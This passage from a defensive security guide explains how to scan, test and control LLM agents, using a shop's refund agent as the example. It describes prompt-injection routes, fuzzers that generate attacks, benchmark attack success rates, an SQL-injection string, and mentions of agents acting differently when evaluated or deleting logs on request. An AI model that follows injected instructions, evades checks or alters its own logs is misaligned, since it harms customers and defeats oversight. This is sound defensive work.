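From this information, AgentFlow builds a graph with three kinds of link. Component links show which parts belong together. They attach the search tool and the memory to the research agent, the email tool to the operations agent, and the approval setting to the email tool. Control-flow links show what can run next. The research agent can run a search or pass control to the operations agent, which can reach the email tool through the approval step. Data-flow links show where information can travel. Search results go back to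 the research agent, its handover message goes to the operations agent, and the operations agent's text goes into the email.

Together, these links form a path from a web page to an outgoing email, although no function passes text directly from one to the other. If a page contains hidden instructions, the approval step may be the only thing that stops the program from emailing whatever they request.

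AgentFlow can't predict whether any of this will happen in a particular run. The model may answer after one search, or it may never hand over the work. So the graph includes every transfer the program permits, and some of the listed paths will never matter in practice.

AgentFlow looks for risks by searching for cases where a prompt can influence an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and text from the agent can enter the tool's inputs. A case can match even if it includes an approval step, so a reviewer still has to judge whether the approval is good enough.

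### Reviewing 4,357 findings

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues reported running this search on all 5,399 GitHub projects they had collected. It found risky paths in 238 projects (4.4%) and produced 4,357 findings. The most common endpoint was a tool that sends something outside the program, found in 129 projects, followed by file access in 74.

Two of the researchers then read the source code behind 100 of the findings and judged 73 to be correct. If those 100 are typical, about 3,180 of the 4,357 findings are real and 1,180 are false, though with a sample of 100 the number of real ones could plausibly be anywhere from 2,800 to 3,500. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 4,357 findings would take one person about 27 working weeks, including seven weeks on false ones.

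An ordinary AppSec team has fewer than 5,399 agent projects. The affected projects had an average of 18 findings each, so reviewing one would take about four and a half hours, and five of the 18 findings would be false positives. A company with 100 similar projects might find four or five that need this review. The company can save time by grouping findings by tool, because one limit on an email tool may address a dozen paths that lead to it.

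In 25 of the 27 reports that Wang and colleagues rejected, the path was real but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had classified it. Thirteen involved reading local files, seven involved database queries that couldn't change anything, and five involved calculators with restricted functions. The calculators are probably harmless, but a query that only reads data can leak it if the agent can also send email, as the refund agent can. A reviewer who dismissed every read-only finding would dismiss the path to the shop's customer records.

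The researchers also inspected 100 agents that had privileged tools but in which AgentFlow had reported no risks, and found nine that it had missed. It usually missed them because developers had written their own code instead of using a standard framework feature, or because the program attached tools while running. At that rate, a company with 50 such agents should expect AgentFlow to have missed something in four or five of them.

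The number of findings also depends heavily on where the search starts. Wang and colleagues start from prompts. Santra and colleagues argue that this starting point reveals little about any particular agent, because a user's prompt reaches the model in every agent. For injection, they start instead from outside content that a tool reads, such as a web page. In 43 agents, ACaM found 1,692 paths for indirect prompt injection, an average of 39 per agent. A separate AI agent checked all of these paths, which is weaker evidence than a person reading the code. However, Santra and colleagues confirmed by hand all 123 paths they rated critical, most of which allowed code execution, and built working attacks for ten of their critical and high-severity findings.

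One of those ten closely resembles the shop's problem. Because one agent's identity check was optional, outsiders could obtain other customers' records by guessing, which worked in two of four attempts. The fix is an ordinary code change, and changing the prompt would not be a substitute.

### A practical scanning order

It makes more sense to start with quick checks whose results are easy to act on. A team that starts with the most advanced analysis may spend weeks on debatable paths while a working payment key remains exposed in a public file.

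A scan should look for secrets first, because an attacker who finds a key doesn't need to manipulate the model. Agent Audit looks for the standard beginnings of common keys, then measures how random the rest of the text is, which helps it ignore placeholders such as "your-key-here". It gives less weight to matches in test files and examples. The scan should include prompts and MCP configuration as well as code. If it finds a working key, the shop should cancel it and issue a new one, since deleting the line leaves the old key in the repository's history.

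Agent Audit reads MCP configuration in nine formats and checks for servers from unverified sources, missing authentication, missing isolation and overly broad file access. It also compares the configuration with an earlier approved version. Other scanners focus on what a server presents to the agent. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a review of MCP defences, MCP-Scan searches tool descriptions for hidden instructions and can restrict an agent to approved tools, while Cisco's scanner also looks for tools with more privileges than they need.

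A tool can be harmful even if its description looks harmless. Santra and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that returns a forecast and also sends the contents of a credentials file to an outsider. They cite earlier research that found a mismatch between the description and the code of MCP tools in 10% to 13% of cases. Some of those mismatches are probably just careless documentation, but a scanner that reads only descriptions can't distinguish them from malicious ones. An organisation should also scan the server's code if it can get it, but it can't do this when an outside company runs the server.

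After that, the team should look for ordinary flaws inside the tools. General scanners remain useful for this, and *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) applies CodeQL to open-source MCP servers to look for well-known types of weakness. But developers need to stop assuming that input is safe because it comes from their own agent. The model may have copied the order number it sends to the lookup tool from a hostile email, for example. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes language models as a possible new source of untrusted input for operations that were already dangerous.

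The simplest adjustment is to have the scanner treat every input to a tool as untrusted. The path it traces then starts inside the tool, so it doesn't have to follow text through the model. Agent Audit does roughly this, and also gives findings in tools a higher starting confidence (0.90) than findings in ordinary functions (0.55). If the lookup tool pastes the order number into a query, the scanner reports SQL injection, and the fix is to use query parameters, as it would be on a website.

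Tracing paths from prompts to tools comes last because it requires the most judgement. It also takes the most computing time, though not enough to be an obstacle. Agent Audit scanned about 22,000 lines of code in under a second, so it can run on every change. AgentFlow typically took 14 seconds per project, and ACaM averaged 57 seconds and $0.77 per agent. A team could run AgentFlow and ACaM overnight, or whenever an agent's tools change.

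### Which results should block a release

The refund agent exists to read an email and, if the claim is good, pay a refund. A rule that blocked every path from untrusted text to a sensitive tool would therefore block the agent permanently. The shop should block the release if the path has no effective limit, such as a missing £100 check in the refund tool. For each stage of the scan, the rules might look like this:

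| Stage | Block the release | Ask a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | A working key in code, a prompt or configuration | A possible key in a test file |
| MCP configuration | An unknown server, access to a whole disk, or a tool that has changed since approval | A server that offers tools the agent doesn't need |
| Flaws inside tools | Tool input that can become a command, code or part of a database query | A path with a safety check that the scanner doesn't recognise |
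| Prompt-to-tool paths | A path to unrestricted code execution, or to paying, deleting or sending without a limit or approval in code | A path with a limit or approval, or one that only reads data |

The words "in code" in the last row are important. A prompt instruction never to refund more than £100 is not a limit, because a hostile email may override it.

A reviewer who accepts a path should record the reason and the limit that makes it acceptable. Later scans can then report only new paths, or old ones whose limit has disappeared. Agent Audit can compare a scan with an earlier one, which also helps a team that starts with hundreds of old findings. Without a record of accepted paths, engineers will see the same email-to-refund warning on every release and soon stop reading the report.

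Teams should be careful about using a scanner's own severity levels to decide what can be released. Agent Audit labels a finding "block" if its confidence is at least 0.92 and hides findings below 0.30, thresholds that Zhang and colleagues set by trial. Confidence measures how likely a flaw is to be real, not how much harm it could do. A finding in a tool starts at 0.90, so without other adjustments it would produce only a warning, even if the tool issues refunds.

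Sanitisers can cause the opposite problem. When Agent Audit detects one, it multiplies its confidence in the finding by 0.2, which would lower a finding in a tool from 0.90 to 0.18 and hide it. It counts input type checks as sanitisers. A type check stops an attack if the tool accepts only whole numbers, but if it merely confirms that the order number is text, `A102' OR '1'='1` passes and the warning may disappear anyway. Santra and colleagues are stricter, recording sanitisers but never treating data as safe because of them. The extra false alarms are probably worth it for tools that pay, send or delete, but probably not for a tool that looks up the weather.

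### What a clean scan can miss

A scanner may report nothing because it couldn't analyse the code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, while running the servers exposed all nine. When Wang and colleagues tried the Agentic Radar scanner on 60 agent projects, it failed on 29. A release process that treats "no findings" as "safe" would approve all of those. ACaM handles this better by marking code it can't resolve as "unknown". If it marks any of the refund tool's code this way, the shop should have somebody read that code.

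The running system may also differ from the code in the repository. *Exposed by Design* (2026) notes that VIPER-MCP, a project that scanned 39,884 repositories for unsafe paths, didn't test any deployed servers. A scan of the shop's code likewise doesn't show the permissions its database grants or changes made without a deployment.

Some attacks don't rely on a flaw in the code. A scanner can find the function that saves notes about customers, but a poisoned note doesn't exist until an attacker sends it. An agent may also issue twenty £100 refunds to one account because nobody thought to set a limit. A scan can find a path from email to refunds, but the team has to run the agent to see how often the model would follow a hostile instruction.

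The team can check its scanner's coverage by comparing the results with the agent's inventory entry. The refund agent has three tools, so if the scanner lists only two, a clean result doesn't cover the third. The team can also plant a known flaw in a copy of the agent, such as a lookup tool that pastes text into a query, and attach the tool the way its engineers normally do. If the scanner finds the flaw when a web form calls the function but misses it when the agent does, it can't properly analyse the framework, and the team has little reason to trust its earlier clean results for agents built that way.

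## Testing behaviour that varies from run to run

Neither scanning nor a single test run can show how often the refund agent would obey a hostile email. If a tester types a hostile order number into the shop's web form and the database returns nothing, the same attack will fail again tomorrow unless somebody changes the code or the data. But the refund agent can respond differently to the same email from one run to the next, so testers have to measure a rate. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants.

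### Why the same email gets different results

Part of the variation comes from sampling, the model's random choice of each next token. Developers can reduce this by lowering the temperature setting, and a temperature of 0 removes most of it. Variation also comes from other text in the prompt. A search of the shop's help pages may retrieve a different passage after somebody edits them, and a note in the agent's memory may lead the model to interpret a customer's second email differently from the first. Tool results can also change what the agent does. If the payment service times out, the model may try again and pay the customer twice.

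The supplier can also replace the model, after which earlier test results describe an agent that no longer exists. Sometimes a single product name covers two models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's September report on its tests of the model, explains that safety filters pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 23% of runs in one prompt injection benchmark.

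### How a small rate grows with repeated attempts

Suppose that each hostile email has a chance p of succeeding. It fails with a chance of 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with a chance of (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, so even a 1% success rate is useful to an attacker.

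Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older model on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, probably because 4.7% is an average over easy and hard targets. If attacks always succeed on one target in ten and never on the other nine, the success rate is 10% after one attempt on each target and still 10% after 100.

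Attackers who adapt push the result the other way. If the refund agent answers a hostile email by asking for a photograph, the attacker can use that reply to write a better email. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt. After 50 attempts, the attacker has an 83% chance of at least one success, compared with about 40% if the attempts were independent and each had a 1% chance. The formula shows why small rates matter, but a team shouldn't use it to promise that an agent will withstand a certain number of attacks.

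### What 300 clean runs show

If the refund agent resists a hostile email in all 300 test runs, its true failure rate may still be above zero. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 independent runs, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A higher rate is possible, but an agent with a higher rate would be even less likely to pass every run.

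Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. Thirty clean runs give a bound of about 10%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many runs, so testing alone is an inefficient way to show that a failure almost never happens.

The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Three hundred runs of one email show how the agent handles that email with that model, prompt and memory, but show little about how it handles different wording. If the shop instead runs 30 different emails ten times each, it still has 300 runs, but only 30 examples of what an attacker might write. Even if all of them fail, as many as 10% of similar emails could still work. Testing more emails is usually more useful than repeating each one more times.

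### Whether a fix worked

Suppose the refund agent pays a false claim in six of 300 runs (2%). An engineer rewrites the prompt, and the agent then pays one in only one of 300 runs (0.33%). This looks like a large improvement.

If the new prompt made no difference, each of the seven failures would have been about equally likely to fall in either batch, like a coin toss. Chance alone would then produce a split at least as uneven as six to one about 12.5% of the time (16 of 128 cases). Fisher's exact test, the standard calculation for such comparisons, gives a similar two-sided p-value of about 0.12, so the result is weak evidence that the new prompt helped. The new version's true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

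The next step is to run more tests. If the same rates held over 600 runs of each version, with 12 failures before the prompt change and two after, the p-value would be about 0.01 and the shop could be fairly confident that the new prompt helps. It should test both versions on the same emails, because otherwise one version may get easier ones.

A fix in deterministic code needs far less repeated testing. If the engineer adds a daily cap on refunds to each account, a handful of ordinary tests can check that the payment tool rejects any refund that would exceed it. The model may still attempt twenty refunds, but the shop's losses no longer depend on how often it does so. This is a good reason to prefer limits in code wherever the shop can write them.

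### Attack success rates in 2026

The most detailed recent measurements come from Anthropic's system cards. The September card reports results on a benchmark that Gray Swan created with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. Contestants in public competitions wrote attacks against leading models, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 that worked well across different models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which the agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. An attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

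| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other developers' models, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, although Gray Swan ran the tests. It tested the other models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. The figures for Fable 5.1 also rest on only five successes in 7,124 runs. Its lead over other developers' models is too large to be luck, but the true rate could easily be half or double the reported one.

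A change in the test can affect results as much as a change in the model. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, on an earlier version of the benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September, the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%. Gray Swan had added newer attacks, and the later tests ran with Anthropic's general safety filters switched on. Comparing July's figure for one model with September's for another could easily mislead.

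Both figures come from fixed sets of attacks, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well on known attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. Its July card therefore also describes tests with attackers that refine their methods. For coding and computer use, this was an automated attacker from Gray Swan that made 200 attempts on each scenario. In the browser tests, professional testers' attacks got ten attempts each. The results for Opus 5, with the model reasoning before it acts, were:

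| Setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios with any success | The same with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

Coding and computer use have almost the same attack success rate per attempt but very different risks. In the computer-use tests, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. In coding, the successes were spread over a third of the scenarios. A team should ask for both the rate per attempt and the share of scenarios with at least one success, because a low average can hide one task that the agent handles badly.

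The attacks on browser use succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios, which is encouraging, but they could still work in up to about 2% of similar ones.

The type of task can matter more than the choice of model. Without safeguards, 0.45% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in coding and 29.7% in browser use. VentureBeat reports a similar contrast for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but when the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

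These tests are harsher than most real attacks in one respect, because the attackers could practise on the test scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and that they are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly. But the refund agent replies to anyone who emails it, so an attacker can practise on the live system unless somebody is watching for repeated attempts.

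The shop can reasonably use the published rates to choose a model, but not to replace its own tests. Fable 5.1 had a 0.0% success rate within 15 attempts in the tool-use scenarios, which are the closest to the refund agent's work, but none of those scenarios included the shop's prompt, its customers' emails or its £100 limit.

### How AgentFuzz finds dangerous inputs

Writing hundreds of test emails by hand is slow, and people tend to think of the same attacks. Fuzzing can automate the work, but traditional fuzzers mostly change characters at random. The refund agent would just respond to a random string by asking the sender to explain the problem.

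*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, describes AgentFuzz, a tool that tests agents with prompts in ordinary language. AgentFuzz starts with a list of dangerous operations, such as running code or querying a database, and uses static analysis to find the functions that lead to them. A language model then reads the names of those functions and writes a request that should make the agent use them. For example, if a calculator function leads to an operation that runs code, the model writes a request to calculate something.

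AgentFuzz runs the agent with that request and records which functions it calls. It scores the attempt on how closely those functions match the intended ones in meaning, and how near the run came to the dangerous operation. It lowers the score of requests it has already tried often. It then rewrites the most promising request, either to steer the agent towards another tool or to satisfy a condition in the code. In one agent, a document search tool ran part of the search text as code, but only if the text contained a certain keyword. AgentFuzz can work out the keyword from the code and put it in the request.

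Liu and colleagues used AgentFuzz to test 20 popular open-source agents and found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of them. They exploited all 34 by hand, which is strong evidence that the flaws are real. An earlier tool based on static analysis found only ten of the flaws and raised 332 false alarms. AgentFuzz took an average of three and a half hours of computing time per agent and cost at most $6.90 in model use, so a company could afford to run it before every major release.

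The number of flaws AgentFuzz missed is harder to estimate. Its reported detection rate of 97% is out of 35 known flaws, and AgentFuzz itself had found 34 of them, so a check on its negative results is more informative. Liu and colleagues examined 83 of the 794 places where AgentFuzz had found nothing, and one was vulnerable. At that rate, it would have missed about ten flaws across all 794, but the real number could be much higher or lower because the estimate is based on a single example.

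The flaw that AgentFuzz missed needed two messages, because the agent stored hostile text from the first and ran it during the second. AgentFuzz looks only for flaws that a single prompt can trigger and that involve operations on its list. It also assumes that the attacker is the person talking to the agent, so it doesn't test hostile web pages or delivery notes. Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to get consistent results, which makes sense for finding flaws in code. At that setting, AgentFuzz can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work against an agent running at its normal settings.

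### How ChainFuzzer tests several tools together

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws that appear only when an agent uses several tools in a row. In its main example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's web page run code on the user's machine.

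ChainFuzzer starts from tools that can do something dangerous and works backwards. It links two tools if one produces something the other can use, such as a web address, or saves a file the other can read. This gives many sequences that no real task would need, so a language model discards the implausible ones. ChainFuzzer then writes a request for each remaining sequence and runs the agent. If the agent skips a step or picks another tool, ChainFuzzer compares the run with the intended sequence and corrects the request.

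It accepts a request once the agent has followed the full sequence five times in a row. This is a sensible compromise to limit the number of runs, but five successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as 55%. In a sample of 200 sequences, the corrected requests worked 95% of the time over ten runs, compared with 27% for the first drafts. Because first drafts fail so often, a tester who tries a sequence once could easily conclude that the agent won't follow it and miss a flaw.

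ChainFuzzer puts a test attack into the request or into outside content the agent reads, then checks the effect on the last tool. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer tries altered versions. In a sample of 100 confirmed flaws, repeating the original attack worked in 18% of trials, while altered versions worked in 89%. This is further evidence against assuming that attempts are independent or treating a model's refusal as a fix.

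Using ChainFuzzer, Wu and colleagues found 365 flaws in 19 of 20 open-source agents, and 302 of them involved more than one tool. This total is not directly comparable with the 34 flaws AgentFuzz found, because the two fuzzers tested different agents and counted flaws differently. Each of ChainFuzzer's 365 flaws ends in one of 199 dangerous tools, so several must share a tool, and one repair may remove more than one flaw. For command execution, ChainFuzzer counts a flaw as soon as text from the attack reaches the operation that runs commands. Some agents are meant to run commands for their users, so a few of these findings may be intended behaviour.

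ChainFuzzer needs the tools' source code, and its results depend on the test environment. For instance, if the test network blocks outgoing requests, it may miss a flaw that would be exploitable in production. Like AgentFuzz, it looks for well-known kinds of code flaw. Neither tool would flag twenty refunds of £100, because paying a refund isn't on either tool's list of dangerous operations.

Other fuzzers cover some of what these two leave out. *AgentVigil* (2025) searches for prompt injections and doesn't need access to the agent's code, so it could be used to test an agent inside a supplier's product, if the contract allows testing. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, which looks for requests that make an agent use excessive resources. It found 36 such flaws across 16 of the 20 agents tested.

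Tests still lack good coverage of slow attacks through memory. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up over several sessions. The shop would have to write its own test, which could send a hostile email on one simulated day and an honest claim from the same customer a week later.

### Checking actions or asking another model

The most reliable way to decide whether each of the 300 runs failed is to check what the agent did. A short script can read the test payment service's records and report any refund that had no matching order, or compare the address on each outgoing email with the address on the order. Anthropic used such a program to verify the attacks in its browser tests. In AgentFuzz, a language model helps choose which request to try next, but code checks whether an attack reached the dangerous operation.

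A script can't easily detect a reply that promises a refund the shop's policy forbids, or one that hints at another customer's address without quoting it. A team can use a second model to judge these replies. This is much cheaper than having people read every reply, but the judge makes mistakes too. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies will report about six failures in 300 runs of a perfect agent, as many as the refund agent had before its fix. The judge may also be open to the same attack, since it reads text that a hostile email has influenced.

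The shop should therefore use scripts to check money, data access and recipients, and use a judge only for the wording of replies. A person should read every reply the judge flags, plus a random sample of those it passes. If the judge misses two of the 20 bad replies people identified, the measured rate of bad replies is probably too low.

A test that checks only the final result can miss a problem. If the model requests 20 refunds and the daily cap blocks 19 of them, the shop has lost little, but the model still followed the attacker's instructions. The test should record attempted actions as well as completed ones. It should also check the agent's memory afterwards, because the agent may refuse a request but still save a poisoned note.

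### A release test for the refund agent

The shop should first list what must not happen, in terms that somebody can check. For example, "the agent pays a refund without a matching order" is clear, but "the agent behaves unsafely" is too vague. The list should include failures that help nobody, such as ignoring honest claims, because otherwise an agent that refuses every email would pass.

Next, the shop holds the test environment constant. It uses a copy of the order database filled with invented customers, and a payment service that moves no money. It records the versions of the model, prompt and tools, uses the live agent's temperature setting, and restores the agent's memory to the same state before each run. It skips this reset when testing memory itself, because the agent's notes must carry over from one run to the next.

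The acceptable rate depends on the harm. The shop's rules might be:

| Outcome | Requirement for release |
|---|---|
| A single false refund | Upper bound of 1% on hostile emails |
| Repeated refunds to one account | A daily cap in code, which ordinary tests confirm |
| Another customer's data in a reply | A lookup that code limits to the sender's own orders, and no failures in 3,000 hostile runs |
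| An honest claim refused or ignored | Upper bound of 5% on ordinary emails |

These rules use the upper bound rather than the observed rate, so a team can't pass by running only ten tests. At the 1% limit for false refunds, if the shop receives 50 hostile emails a month and the cap limits each refund to £100, it would lose about £50 a month. But an attacker who finds wording that works every time could take £100 a day from one account, or £3,000 in a month. The shop can accept the 1% rate only if somebody would notice those payments within a few days.

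Setting a 1% upper bound on the failure rate takes about 300 runs if no failures are allowed. Even a good agent, with a true failure rate of 0.1%, would fail that test about a quarter of the time. If the shop does 473 runs and allows one failure, the bound is still 1%, but the same agent passes 92% of the time. If each run costs 3p in model use, the extra runs cost about £5, far less than an engineer's time spent investigating a false alarm.

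The team has to choose the number of runs before it starts testing. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-run test. If the team repeats the test until the agent passes, the chance of a pass within ten tries is about 40%.

The shop repeats the test after any change that calls for a new design review. The supplier may also update the model without notice, so the shop should request a fixed version where it can and run a smaller test every night. A nightly test of thirty emails is too small to measure a 1% rate, but it would quickly reveal a jump to 20%.

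### When the tests stop being useful

A set of tests that the agent always passes may have become too easy. Anthropic retired one benchmark after its models had scored near the maximum for several releases and the results no longer distinguished one model from the next. The shop can check its own tests by weakening a copy of the agent, for instance by deleting the instruction to look up the order first. If the failure rate doesn't rise, the tests probably don't cover that part of the agent's behaviour.

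Teams can also use real attacks to check their tests. When a hostile email succeeds against the live agent, the team should run it 100 times in the test environment. If it never works there, the environment differs from production in some important way, perhaps because the test copy of the agent has an empty memory. If it works 30 times, the environment is fine but the test emails lacked an obvious example, and the team should add it along with several variations.

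## Limiting, recording and stopping agents in production

The refund agent can pass its release test and still fail in its first week. The test consists of 473 runs on emails that shop staff wrote or collected. At 150 refund emails a day, the live agent will exceed that number by its fourth working day, and some of the emails will come from people looking for wording that works. Testers reset the agent's memory before each run, but in production it accumulates notes about real customers, and couriers keep typing new delivery notes. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies add that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so a good test result may not carry over to production.

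Checks before release can't cover data that doesn't exist yet. In production, the shop also needs to check each action as the agent attempts it, keep a record it can trust, and be able to stop the agent quickly.

### One refund through five controls

An agent that handles refund requests needs its own identity before it acts on a customer's email. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificate, which would let the order database verify that a request comes from the refund agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, warns against the common shortcut of giving the agent a person's login.

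The code around the model uses the agent's key to request a token, a credential that lets it read this customer's orders for five minutes. Many agents carry a long-lived API key instead, because that is often the fastest way to get an agent working. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove who is using it and often sits unprotected in a configuration file or log. A thief who copies a five-minute token has little time to use it, and the shop can bind the token to the agent's key so that a copy is useless without that key. The code keeps the token out of the prompt, so the model can't reveal it.

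The model reads the order and outputs a request to refund £38. Before the refund tool runs, the code sends this request to a policy check, a separate program that decides whether the agent may issue the refund now. It confirms that the order belongs to the sender, that the kettle cost £38 and that the account is under its daily cap. The program never reads the email, so text hidden there can't influence it.

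The program should check every request, not just the first. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent that received broad access at start-up and kept relying on it. An attacker who compromised one of its components could use account functions that should have needed a fresh check, then move on to the agents that handled billing and refunds. If the program checks each request, a refund limit lowered at 10:00 applies to a refund at 10:01.

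In this case, the policy check finds the earlier refund and asks for approval. A member of staff sees the order, the amount and the date of the last refund, and approves. The approval covers one refund of £38 on this order, so if the model then requests £83, the check rejects it. The agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a hostile email could give the agent a reason to skip approval for this refund.

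Finally, the payment service, the policy check and the approval screen each write to a log that the agent doesn't have the credentials to change. The agencies illustrate the danger of letting an agent change logs with the example of one that installs software updates. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it to.

The shop also has to decide what the agent does when the policy check is unavailable. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people. Some customers would wait longer for their money, but if the agent paid whenever the check was unavailable, attackers would have a reason to disable the check.

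### Advice and specifications

Three texts from 2026 cover these controls, but only one has enough technical detail for an engineer to build from. In May, Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, and its counterparts in Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published advice. NIST's ten tenets for agent identity, from 27 October, are design principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because a September executive order requires federal agencies to use that term, but the tenets apply to ordinary agents like the shop's.

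OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, a technical specification announced on 2 September (OWASP, 2026), defines the messages that an agent's software exchanges with a separate "guardian" program at set points called hooks. One hook comes just before each tool call.

| | ASD's ACSC and partners | NIST's tenets, from Biometric Update | *Agent Control Standard*, version 0.1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Own keys or certificate for each agent; no access for unregistered agents | An accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched the agent | An identifier for each session and request; stronger signatures are optional |
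| Access | Minimum privileges; temporary credentials for high-impact actions | Minimal, temporary and revocable | Left to the organisation's policy |
| Check before acting | A central decision on each request | Permissions kept separate from what the agent decides to try | The guardian can allow, deny, modify, ask or defer |
| Approval | Required for high-impact actions | People step in when the stakes rise | Available through "ask" |
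| Records | No write access to logs for agents | A tamper-evident trail that the agent can't alter | A chain of hashes across the session |

The three largely agree, but they differ on how to make the access decision. NIST wants deterministic decisions as part of the defence against confused deputies. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend hard limits, but suggest using a second agent to check tasks against policy as well. The Agent Control Standard specifies which answers the guardian can give and leaves the organisation to decide how the guardian reaches them. If the shop's guardian were a language model that read the customer's email, the same hidden text might fool both it and the agent, so ordinary code is the better choice for payments.

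The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out the refund agent, which handles customer records and pays out money. Many companies will deploy such agents anyway, but the advice is a good reason to start with one that only drafts refunds.

A product can conform to the Agent Control Standard and still leave gaps that matter to the shop. The specification defines 16 hooks, but its mandatory core requires only six. The hook for saving to memory isn't one of them, so a poisoned note might not reach the guardian until the agent uses it. Each log entry contributes to a running hash, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But only an optional profile requires the chain to cover the content of each request. Without it, someone might be able to change £38 to £380 in the record without breaking the chain. The shop should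 require the memory hook and this profile when it buys a product, and copy the latest hash to a separate system each day in case somebody rebuilds the whole chain.

Products that do all this across different agents don't exist yet. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide. The README for the *Agent Control Standard* describes version 0.1 as a public preview. It leaves sample implementations, and changes that would let MCP itself support denying or modifying a call, to later versions. 01net.it's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* names Michael Bargury of Zenity, a vendor, as the standard's co-creator.

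Individual products already have some of these controls. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* describes a check for agents in one product, which runs before each tool call and can allow the call, deny it or ask a person. Microsoft has also proposed a cross-framework specification, the Agent Control Specification, which is still in preview. According to the specification, existing policy engines can make deterministic decisions but don't define when to check an agent or what information to collect. The shop's engineers would therefore have to write the code that passes the customer's earlier refund to the policy engine.

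If an agent runs inside the helpdesk supplier's product and has no hooks, the shop can put the check in its own payment service. The check won't have access to the prompt or the agent's memory, but it can still refuse the twentieth refund.

### Why few teams write allow-lists

An allow-list names the systems, data and actions that an agent may use, and other software blocks everything else. The refund agent's list could be four lines long. Yet in Illumio's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported by Help Net Security, only a quarter of respondents chose explicitly defining an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Guardrails built into the AI, outside containment and human oversight ranked near the top.

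Some of the three-quarters of organisations that didn't name permission limits may still have them. Respondents could name only two controls, and someone who chose "outside containment" may use allow-lists to provide it. Illumio also sells containment software. Even so, the low ranking is surprising, because most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat.

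Although 84% of respondents claimed visibility, only 49% could audit every action, which suggests that many companies would struggle to write an accurate list. Three in four organisations had experienced an AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year, and about a quarter had found AI connecting to a system without security approval.

Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio attributes the resistance to friction. It is hard to predict what a new agent will need, and nobody wants to break the workflow that made it useful. Teams therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but he says that day "rarely comes". His explanation is plausible. A head of customer service who gets a complaint every time the list blocks a legitimate refund, but never hears about the attacks it stops, will want to loosen it.

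The shop can reduce the friction by running the list for two weeks without enforcing it. It sets a date for enforcement before the trial begins. During the trial, the software records each action it would have blocked, and the owner decides which ones the agent really needs. Two weeks in October won't include everything that happens at Christmas, so the owner also needs a quick way to request additions to the list. The team shouldn't allow everything the agent did during the trial without review, because that might include an attack.

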